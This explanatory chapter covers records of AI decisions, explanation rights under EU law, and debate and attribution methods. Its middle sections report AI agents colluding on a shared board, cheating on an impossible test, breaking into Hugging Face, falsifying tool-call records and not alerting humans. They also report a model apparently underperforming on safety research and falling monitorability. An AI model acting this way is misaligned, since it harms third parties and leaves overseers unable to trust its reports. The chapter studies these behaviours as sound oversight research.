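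## Traces in deployed systems and in legal rights to an explanation

Neither a loan applicant nor a bank that rents its model from another company can read the model's activations, because that requires access to the network itself. They have to rely on the records a deployed system produces in ordinary use. Three common records are a log of what the system did, the chain of thought it wrote, and a summary of that chain of thought for users.

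### A log, a chain of thought and a summary

Suppose the bank turns its loan model into an agent, which acts by sending commands, called tool calls, to other software. The log for one applicant might read:

1. 10:02:11. Opened the application.
2. 10:02:14. Requested a credit report. Received two pages.
3. 10:02:20. Calculated 950 / 2,500. Received 0.38.
4. 10:02:31. Sent the refusal letter.

Ordinary software writes this log, so it is good evidence that these steps ran. If the log is complete, it also rules out other actions, such as looking up loan defaults in the applicant's street. But it doesn't show why the model sent the letter. The application contains the postcode, and line 1 would be the same whether the postcode determined the decision or the model ignored it.

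The raw chain of thought may contain a reason for the action. It takes the kinds of experiment described earlier to find out whether that reason influenced the action and what the text left out.

Users of many commercial models see only a summary of the chain of thought, usually written by a model. OpenAI, for example, treats its models' raw reasoning as a trade secret. The hint experiments mostly tested raw chains of thought, so their disclosure rates don't apply to these summaries. A summary can leave out an influence that the raw text disclosed, and summarizing can't reliably recover one that the raw text omitted. A direct test would count how often the summary still mentions a hint when the raw chain of thought does. Outsiders usually can't run this test because they see only one of the two texts.

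| Record | What it secures by itself | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Log of actions and tool calls | Execution of the logged actions, if nobody has tampered with the log | Why the system acted |
| Raw chain of thought | That the model wrote this text before it acted | Dependence, completeness, meaning and correctness |
| Displayed summary | None of the five claims | Everything above, and whether the summary matches the raw text |

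### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

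In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a string of text called a flag. The test's developers estimate that in about 30–40% of the tasks, the flag can't be retrieved through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in software they shared, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this collaboration.

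METR worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. It used only text, without the activation readings that Anthropic's audits get from natural language autoencoders.

The messages and actions showed who took part and in what order. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and the attack spread the next day. By that afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack.

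Even these findings took some reconstruction. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. To test the method, it hid known times and estimated them from the surrounding ones. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, and the test mostly covered stretches where known times were plentiful. METR also took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for their senders. For 93 messages it found the exact action that sent each one, and for six more it found a likely sender.

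Agents had falsified some tool-call records in at least 7% of the transcripts. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, but METR couldn't rule out subtler cases.

### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. Yet they kept looking for ways to cheat for days afterwards, which would have been puzzling from their actions alone. Their messages and chains of thought show that they kept looking because they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. This belief was false, and METR could identify it only because the agents had written it down.

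METR also relied on the written reasoning to conclude that agents knew the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, but the statements were explicit. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

METR was less certain about motive. It had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason they gave:

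| Reason | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are nearly tied. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%, but METR believes these two motives were often hard to tell apart. METR had no time to check the tags closely and concludes only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer. The agents' actions fit this reading, since they could already generate flags and stolen answers would have done little to solve the problem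 they thought they had.

Even accurate tags would show only the reasons the agents wrote, which may not have driven their behaviour, as with the remarks about survival in Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario. METR couldn't run a similar test on these agents because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident.

The agents' training, which they never mentioned, could also have influenced them. One researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests on the board. OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave the effects of training out of the investigation. Some agents did act on their stated wish to help others, risking their own tasks in experiments that could benefit only the other agents. Those actions are better evidence of their motive than their words alone, but a trained habit of cooperation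 could produce both.

The chains of thought were also hard to understand. Many consisted of clipped notes full of names and abbreviations the agents had invented, and METR marked some passages in its paraphrases as uncertain.

### Summaries of the transcripts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and their mistakes are some indirect evidence about the reliability of model-written summaries. One invented differences between two datasets. Another described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocuous description, but didn't clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive. METR considers that account substantially misleading.

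METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This is an especially serious flaw in a summariser used to check whether a chain of thought is a rationalization. Sol was also one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

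These were long research reports on unusually difficult material, so they don't provide an error rate for the short summaries that chatbots display. METR also thinks a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

Summaries written by people lose information too. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) lists learning about the scorer as the agents' most common reason but omits the warning that nobody had checked the tags closely. The public can also read little of the original reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published version, so METR paraphrased others.

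### Who chose the records

The investigators visited OpenAI three times, and their findings changed as they received more data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When METR traced a sample of messages to their authors, most of the authors were missing from this set. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set. METR learned only at this stage that agents had falsified some of the records.

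If METR had stopped after the first visit, its report would have relied on an unrepresentative sample of genuine transcripts. A log can therefore mislead readers because of who selected it, even if every line is accurate.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, agreed the questions in advance and could remove non-public information from the report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. According to METR, the period began on 26 June, but almost everything the investigators read dates from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of similar message boards during training since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

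METR took no payment, though it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It found the company forthcoming and considers the investigation an excellent precedent. It also acknowledges that, when negotiating edits, it considered that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after accidents.

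Despite these limits, the investigation provides evidence that the earlier experiments can't, because it examines real damage caused by agents, without planted hints or an invented blackmail scenario. The agents' chains of thought openly discussed much of what they were doing. METR thinks impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This is plausible, but the incident had no control group, so measuring the effect would require running the same agents on solvable tasks under the same conditions.

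### Whether written reasoning will stay informative

The agents' openness is useful only if later models share it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Part of the evidence was that these models couldn't do long serial reasoning without writing it down, which is the argument from difficulty.

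On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers are less able to identify important aspects of its behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

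OpenAI later reported a further decline in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The study relies on two indirect measures, which it calls imperfect, and one of them is how well a model reasons without writing anything down. As that ability improves, the argument from difficulty applies to fewer tasks.

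thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI report that researchers had noticed Astra doing poor work on safety research, and that in most of these sessions its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform. OpenAI then gave it otherwise matched coding tasks under two descriptions. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. The comparison shows that the description affected performance, which the original sessions couldn't establish, but it doesn't show that Astra underperformed on purpose. An OpenAI researcher suggested that Astra may find such tasks dubious but not want to refuse them openly.

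### A right to the procedure actually applied

METR got its records because OpenAI agreed to share them, but an applicant who has been refused a loan usually needs a legal right to information about the decision. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted these words on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment.

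The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce that result. The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people couldn't understand them. A complete printout of a rule-based program's reasoning could therefore fail the standard even if it were perfectly faithful.

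The word "actually" rules out the opposite failure, an explanation like the four-step loan trace, which is short and clear but doesn't describe the procedure that led to the refusal. The Court also requires that people can understand which of their personal data the system used and how, so the bank would have to mention the postcode. It can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse. The judgment therefore requires much of what makes an explanation faithful under the checklist, in a form that the applicant can follow. It doesn't require the bank to show that the refusal was right, although one purpose of the explanation is to help the applicant challenge it. As with argument graphs, a challenge to the stated reasons can change the result only if the decision depends on them.

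The Court suggested that in a case like this it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank can run this test of dependence without understanding the model's internal workings. It could truthfully tell the applicant that repayments of 28% of income would have led to approval. But if the bank varies only the repayments, its answer will leave out the postcode, and the applicant can't tell which changes the bank didn't try.

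A company may also object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. It must then submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The authority or court may therefore see records that the applicant never sees.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which also covers decisions that a person makes using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including assessments of people's creditworthiness, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. This wording lets the organisation omit more than "the procedure and principles actually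 applied" does. A bank might argue that the postcode was only a minor element, and an applicant would need evidence like the two-mile test to prove otherwise. The bank must provide the explanation even if it rents the model, in which case it may have only a log and a displayed summary.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so applicants probably cannot rely on it with confidence until the later date.

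## Experiments with people who read arguments for both sides

Under the laws in the last section, people get an explanation so that they can judge a decision. The explanation may help them find mistakes, or it may only make the decision easier to accept. Psychologists have long known that people become more inclined to believe a claim after thinking through an explanation for it. They call this the **explanation effect**.

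Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, had twenty practising auditors evaluate an expert system's outputs. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected the same in other fields where people can't easily check whether a decision was correct. In those fields, greater acceptance might reflect better understanding or only more deference.

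A more recent experiment could distinguish these because an independent panel of experts had judged the same cases. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that people screening ideas were more likely to make the decision an AI recommended when they saw its recommendation. Adding a written explanation made them more likely still to follow it, especially when the AI recommended rejection. Some of those recommendations were wrong, so people who read explanations rejected more ideas that the panel thought should have advanced.

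### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks the problem is the recommendation. He imagines two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what the other person is considering and gives evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative. Miller wants decision tools to work like Prudence, an approach he calls **evaluative AI**. At the bank, instead of printing "refuse", the tool would let a loan officer who was leaning towards approval ask for the evidence for and against approving the loan, then for and against refusing it.

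Miller's argument draws on research into how experts decide. They use intuition to narrow the options, then look for evidence on each one in turn, and the good ones look for evidence against an option as well as for it. A recommendation can make people fixate on one option before they have done this. It also gives them a second problem, since a doctor, for example, must judge the system's reasoning as well as the patient's illness. Miller recommends his approach only for fairly important decisions that people have time to think about.

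When Miller described the two friends to an audience of over 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. But people don't always like what helps them. In experiments he cites, designs that forced people to think, for example by making them decide before they saw a recommendation, slightly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations, yet participants liked those designs least.

Le and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, had 302 people judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. They chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. Participants gave probabilities, which the researchers marked with the Brier score:

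Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

| What participants saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence, without the price range it referred to | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
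| Evidence for and against every price range | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

Showing people evidence for every option gave the best score. Compared with showing a recommendation, it reduced agreement with the model's mistakes by about 21 percentage points, but also reduced agreement with its correct answers by about 7. That trade-off is worthwhile when the model is wrong half the time. If people behaved the same way with a better model, a recommendation would lead to more correct choices than evidence for every option once the model was right more than about 76% of the time, even if every avoided mistake became a correct choice.

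The evidence can also mislead. For one house, all the evidence about the medium price range supported it, and there was strong evidence against the high range. Every participant who saw this evidence chose medium, but the price was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each person. One group could click to see the evidence for and against. Miller's proposal assumes that people will explore the evidence when nobody gives them an answer, but these participants engaged with it only superficially, despite bonuses of up to £6 for accuracy. Le and colleagues had shown some of the evidence by default, which may partly explain why their results differed.

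Average accuracy can also hide an effect on the kind of mistakes people make. Suppose two loan officers each assess 100 applicants who would default and 100 who would repay. The first refuses 70 of the defaulters and 20 of the others. The second refuses 80 of the defaulters and 30 of the others. Each makes 150 correct decisions, but the second refuses ten more people who would have repaid.

Signal detection theory separates how well someone tells the cases apart, d′, from how much evidence they require, c:

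d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of defaulters an officer refuses, F is the share of good borrowers the officer refuses, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Both officers have a d′ of 1.37, but c is 0.16 for the first and −0.16 for the second, who needs less evidence to refuse.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift of this kind among 290 people who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. The AI's help was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations required less evidence to accept a theme than people without AI. Their threshold, c, was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation didn't differ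 significantly in threshold from people without AI. They took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling true themes from false ones, but this knowledge had no effect on their thresholds. Benk and Miller take this to mean that expertise offers no protection, though they tested lay participants on word puzzles, not professionals on their own work. A lower threshold isn't always worse. Without AI, participants were very reluctant to accept a theme (c was about 1.16), so accepting more may have helped some of them.

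### Fact-checking with one side or both

The evidence in these experiments was mostly scores for parts of the input. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested written arguments instead. Eighty people checked claims that others had written from Wikipedia facts and designed to be hard to verify. Each person saw 20 claims, half of them true, with either no help or one of four kinds of help.

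One group saw the ten most relevant passages from Wikipedia. Another saw a short explanation in which ChatGPT, given the same passages, said whether the claim was true and why. A third saw two ChatGPT texts side by side, one written to support the claim and one to refute it. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time. The table shows how often participants judged correctly, depending on whether the one-sided explanation for that claim was right or wrong:

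| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Readers had almost the same overall accuracy with one-sided explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which needed more scrutiny.

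Arguments for both sides raised accuracy on those claims from 35% to 56%, but lowered it by 14 points on the others. Overall accuracy was roughly 69%, lower than with either passages or one-sided explanations. With only 16 people in each group, the smaller differences are uncertain. As with house prices, arguments for both sides seemed to help when the model was wrong and to leave out a useful answer when it was right, and readers usually don't know which is the case.

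Some of the benefit also came from ChatGPT arguing poorly for the side it was assigned. In about 27% of judgements made after reading both sides, participants noticed that the two texts agreed, sometimes because ChatGPT had written that a claim was true when told to refute it. A newer model would probably argue the false side better and give fewer such clues.

ChatGPT could already mislead people at times, even when they read arguments for both sides. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The supporting text repeated that he ranks third, and the refuting text put him fifth. Neither text could respond to the other, and some readers believed the false claim.

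Withholding the model's answer isn't always possible. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines judges who could see the output of an AI system they knew was usually right. In its two studies, it was difficult to give these judges further useful help.

### Two models before a judge

In a **debate**, each side can respond to the other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It works like this:

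1. Two models receive opposite answers to a question.
2. They take turns arguing for their answers and attacking each other's arguments.
3. A judge, who knows less about the question than they do, decides who won.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winner receives a reward.

The judge here has to weigh the text, whereas in an argument graph the winner is calculated with a formula. Advocates of debate argue that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to keep a false story consistent under questioning, while an honest opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the liar disputes the flaw, the debate moves to that narrower point and can keep narrowing until the judge can settle the matter directly. In the baseball example, the honest side could quote the sentence that ranks Torre fifth.

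In an early test, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the full passage were no more accurate with these arguments than without them, although excerpts from the passage did help. In a second study, the researchers added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

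Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with the same kind of question in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Human debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they revealed. For comparison, other judges questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after questioning one expert.

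In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate, as advocates of debate predict.

In both successful studies, judges learned about the story only from the debaters, but they could trust the quotations to be genuine. A debater could therefore answer a lie about the story with evidence that the judge could read. The debates were also longer than those of Parrish and colleagues, so the judges' access to the text may not be the only reason for the different results.

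The sizes of the gains in the two studies aren't comparable. Judges in Khan and colleagues' debates learned what happened in the story, which would have helped even if the two sides hadn't disagreed. The single experts in the other study also provided quotations, so its 10-point difference is the better estimate of what an opponent adds.

Judges often already have opinions about real-world questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, with judges who held strong beliefs about the pandemic. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for language models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs.

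In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61%, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028). The judges were still wrong about two times in five after debate. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this rise does not support the paper's claim that the benefit carried over.

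*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025) that tested several ways of supervising a stronger AI system, all set up as games. Debate had the highest success rate when the skill gap between supervisor and system was fixed, but every method, including debate, did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

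The main objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can hide a lie in an argument so long that the honest debater can't find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano described this problem of **obfuscated arguments** in *Debate update* (2020).

Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is in fact the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each one contains no factor. The honest debater can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but finding the factors would take far too long. The test shows that at least one of the 1,000 claims is false, but not which. If the honest debater picks a range at random, it will almost certainly pick one without a factor and lose the point.

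The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because the same 1,000 claims would be a sound argument if the number were prime. In this example, a judge who understood the quick test could rely on that instead, but many real questions have no such test. The honest debater can't point to the flaw in the lie here, as the case for debate assumed it could.

One reply is that this hasn't been the main cause of failure so far. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the errors in their debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which should become rarer as debaters become more skilled. When judges questioned a single expert, 52% of errors came from the expert obscuring the relevant evidence. But the questions were about short stories, where one quotation can often settle a dispute, so the reply is less convincing for a long proof or a large computer program.

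Another reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), changes the rules so that one debater splits a claim into parts and the other estimates the probability that each part is true. In the example, instead of having to find the false part, the second debater could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Those small doubts add up to serious doubt about the whole claim. The dishonest debater can't show that any single estimate is wrong, because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

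They prove that an honest debater can win under these rules without much more computation than its opponent, as long as the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. This condition matters because, in the example, a dishonest estimator could still give each range 99.9% if the number were prime, and the honest side would have to win over a difference of 0.1 percentage points. The proof also assumes that the judge is reliable on the small questions at the end, and a tired loan officer may not be.

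### Persuasion by quantity

Even without obfuscation, a judge may choose the more persuasive side instead of the more accurate one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

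The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems remained more persuasive after the experts trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments.

The AI's advantage seemed to come from producing large amounts of information quickly. After the coaching, experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. If an adviser can persuade people by supplying more information faster, a change of mind is poor evidence that its conclusion is true. Twenty facts about repayments may persuade a loan officer more than three would, even if the other seventeen are irrelevant.

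This is a greater problem for a single adviser than for a debate. Two copies of the same model can produce information equally fast, so speed alone favours neither. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgements, which suggests that the truth can then be an advantage. But their judges could read genuine quotations, and a judge who can't check the facts may still favour the side that offers more of them. An experiment on explanations therefore needs to measure whether people end up right, not just whether they agree with the model, and to do so separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong.

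### How the model reached its own answer

Suppose the bank adopts debate and it works well. One model argues for refusing the applicant, another argues for approving them, and the loan officer correctly approves the loan. The officer still doesn't know that the bank's original model refused the applicant because of their postcode.

Each debater made the best case it could for its assigned side and would have argued the other side if assigned it, so its arguments weren't a report of its own reasons. In Si and colleagues' study, ChatGPT wrote arguments for and against the same claim. Even a text that matched ChatGPT's own verdict might have had nothing to do with how it reached that verdict. A reader who found the right answer by comparing the two texts therefore learned nothing about ChatGPT's reasoning, only about the claim.

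A debate could be about the model itself, with one side claiming that the postcode influenced the refusal and the other denying it. To settle this, they would need evidence about the model, such as the result of changing only the postcode and running the model again. The arguments could help the officer understand that result, but they couldn't replace it.

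## How traces and arguments rank against other types of explanation

Researchers have developed several types of explanation besides traces and arguments. For example, the bank can change only the applicant's postcode and run the model again to see how the result compares. No single ranking covers all the types, because the order depends on whether a study measures how readily people accept a decision, how accurately the explanation represents the model, how well readers can predict the model, or how good the readers' own decisions are.

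### The other types

**Feature attribution** gives each part of the input a score for its effect on the output. Suppose the bank removes facts from an application and measures the model's chance of refusing, with these invented results:

| Facts the model receives | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Postcode only | 0.3 |
| High repayments, missed card payments or both, but no postcode | 0.4 |
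| Postcode plus high repayments, missed card payments or both | 0.9 |

A simple method called leave-one-out removes one fact at a time and scores it by how much the chance of refusal falls. Removing the postcode lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.4, so the postcode scores 0.5. Repayments and missed payments both score zero, because removing either one changes nothing while the other remains.

**Shapley values**, which come from game theory, reduce this problem. The calculation adds the facts one at a time, in each of the six possible orders for three facts, and averages how much each fact raises the chance of refusal. The postcode scores 0.4 and the other two facts score 0.2 each. The three scores add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

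A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change that would have altered the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had lived two miles away. An explanation by **similar past cases** shows earlier applications that the network represents similarly, such as those of three refused applicants with high repayments.

A **circuit** is a group of connected parts inside a network that together carry out a step in its computation. In the loan model, for example, researchers might find a circuit that runs from the postcode, through a feature for poor districts, to the word "refuse". The attribution graph that linked Dallas to Austin through Texas was a rough map of such a circuit.

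Finally, the bank could use a **model built to be interpretable**, such as a small decision tree. A more elaborate example is a concept bottleneck model. It scores the application on named concepts, such as "heavy debts" and "steady job", and calculates its decision from those scores.

### What people accept

The auditors in Ye and Johnson's experiment saw three types of explanation, which the researchers based on a theory of argument. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, describes almost the same three types, though he calls a justification a "deep" explanation. For the loan, they might read:

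- **Trace.** Repayments are 38% of income and the limit is 35%, so the answer is no.
- **Strategy.** The system checked repayments before savings, because most unsuitable applications fail on repayments.
- **Justification.** People who already owe this much have little to spare when other bills rise, so they are more likely to fall behind.

Justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, found something similar with 260 students who matched products to manufacturing processes. Traces helped them reproduce the system's reasoning, and justifications helped them endorse its conclusion. Most of their opinions of the system, including how easy they thought it was to use, depended strongly on whether it gave justifications.

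The effect on ease of use suggests that a justification improves people's general impression of a system, so their ratings are poor evidence about the explanation itself. Both experiments also used simulated expert systems, so they show how people respond to each kind of text, whether or not it reflects a program's real steps.

Southwick points out that an explanation can make users happy with a conclusion without giving them the information to refute it. He proposes a stricter standard than acceptance, that a good explanation should let users either act on the conclusion or refute it. By this standard, the trace does better than its ratings suggest. An applicant who reads that repayments are 38% of income can produce bank statements showing 28%, while the justification contains no figure to dispute. But the trace can't help someone who wants to argue that 35% is an unreasonable limit.

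### What each family can say about the model

In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed over 110 methods for explaining language-processing models and sorted them into five families. They decline to name the most faithful family because the methods within each vary so much, but they describe each family's strengths and weaknesses.

Explanations that cite similar past cases are intuitive, but they show only which examples the network treats as alike, not how it learned to do so. Researchers have mostly tested whether people find them convincing. Influence functions, a related method, estimate how a decision would change if one training example were missing, but these estimates can be fragile in deep networks.

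Among explanations based on a network's internal structure, the survey discusses single neurons and attention weights, which control how much a network draws on each token when it processes another. One team trained a model to guess people's occupations while giving almost no attention weight to "he" and "she". The model still used gender, so anyone who relied on the weights would have missed the bias.

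Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. They are tied to the model's computation, but they don't measure how much each input contributed to the output. If a score is the sum of each fact's value times a weight, the gradient for a fact is only its weight, so a fact with a small weight and a very large value may contribute most of the score and still look unimportant. One method in this family, guided backpropagation, produces sensible-looking pictures even when the network's weights are random.

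Lyu and colleagues group leave-one-out and Shapley values with other methods that involve changing something and observing the output. These methods are designed to find causes, and researchers have tested them for faithfulness more often than other types of explanation. LIME, another method in this group, fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour around one case. When researchers applied LIME to models they could already read, it recovered 90% of the important features.

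Someone can still hide a bias from these methods, because they often feed the model unnatural inputs. The survey describes a model that uses race or gender when an input looks natural, but only harmless facts when parts seem to be missing. LIME and SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) then make the model look unbiased, although it is biased in every real case. A bank could hide its use of postcodes in the same way. This would be harder with the two-mile test, because an application with a different postcode looks like any other application.

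The last family consists of models that explain themselves, including those that write an explanation after the answer. Training these models on human-written explanations rewards only plausibility. Some designs instead select a few words from the input and base the prediction on those words alone. The predictor may still rely on something superficial, such as how many words the system selected.

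So a self-explanation written after the answer ranks below feature attribution on faithfulness by default, because an attribution score at least comes from a measurement of the model. Attribution has this advantage only if the measurement is sound.

### Agreement and validity

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, proposed two conditions for a faithful explanation. **Agreement** requires the explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the model or its input:

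|observed change − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

In the loan example, the Shapley values predict that removing repayments and missed payments together will lower the chance of refusal by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The chance of refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.3, a drop of 0.6. The error is 0.2, so the explanation passes if the tolerance is 0.25 and fails if it is 0.1.

**Validity** requires the changed input to be of a kind that appeared in the training data. If a loan model was trained only on applications that list an income, it may respond strangely to a blank income field, and that response is weak evidence of how the model uses income.

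They find that each common type fails at least one condition:

| Type of explanation | Condition it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores | Agreement | The effect of a tiny change need not match the effect of removing a fact |
| Scores from removing or replacing inputs | Validity | The altered inputs are unlike the training data |
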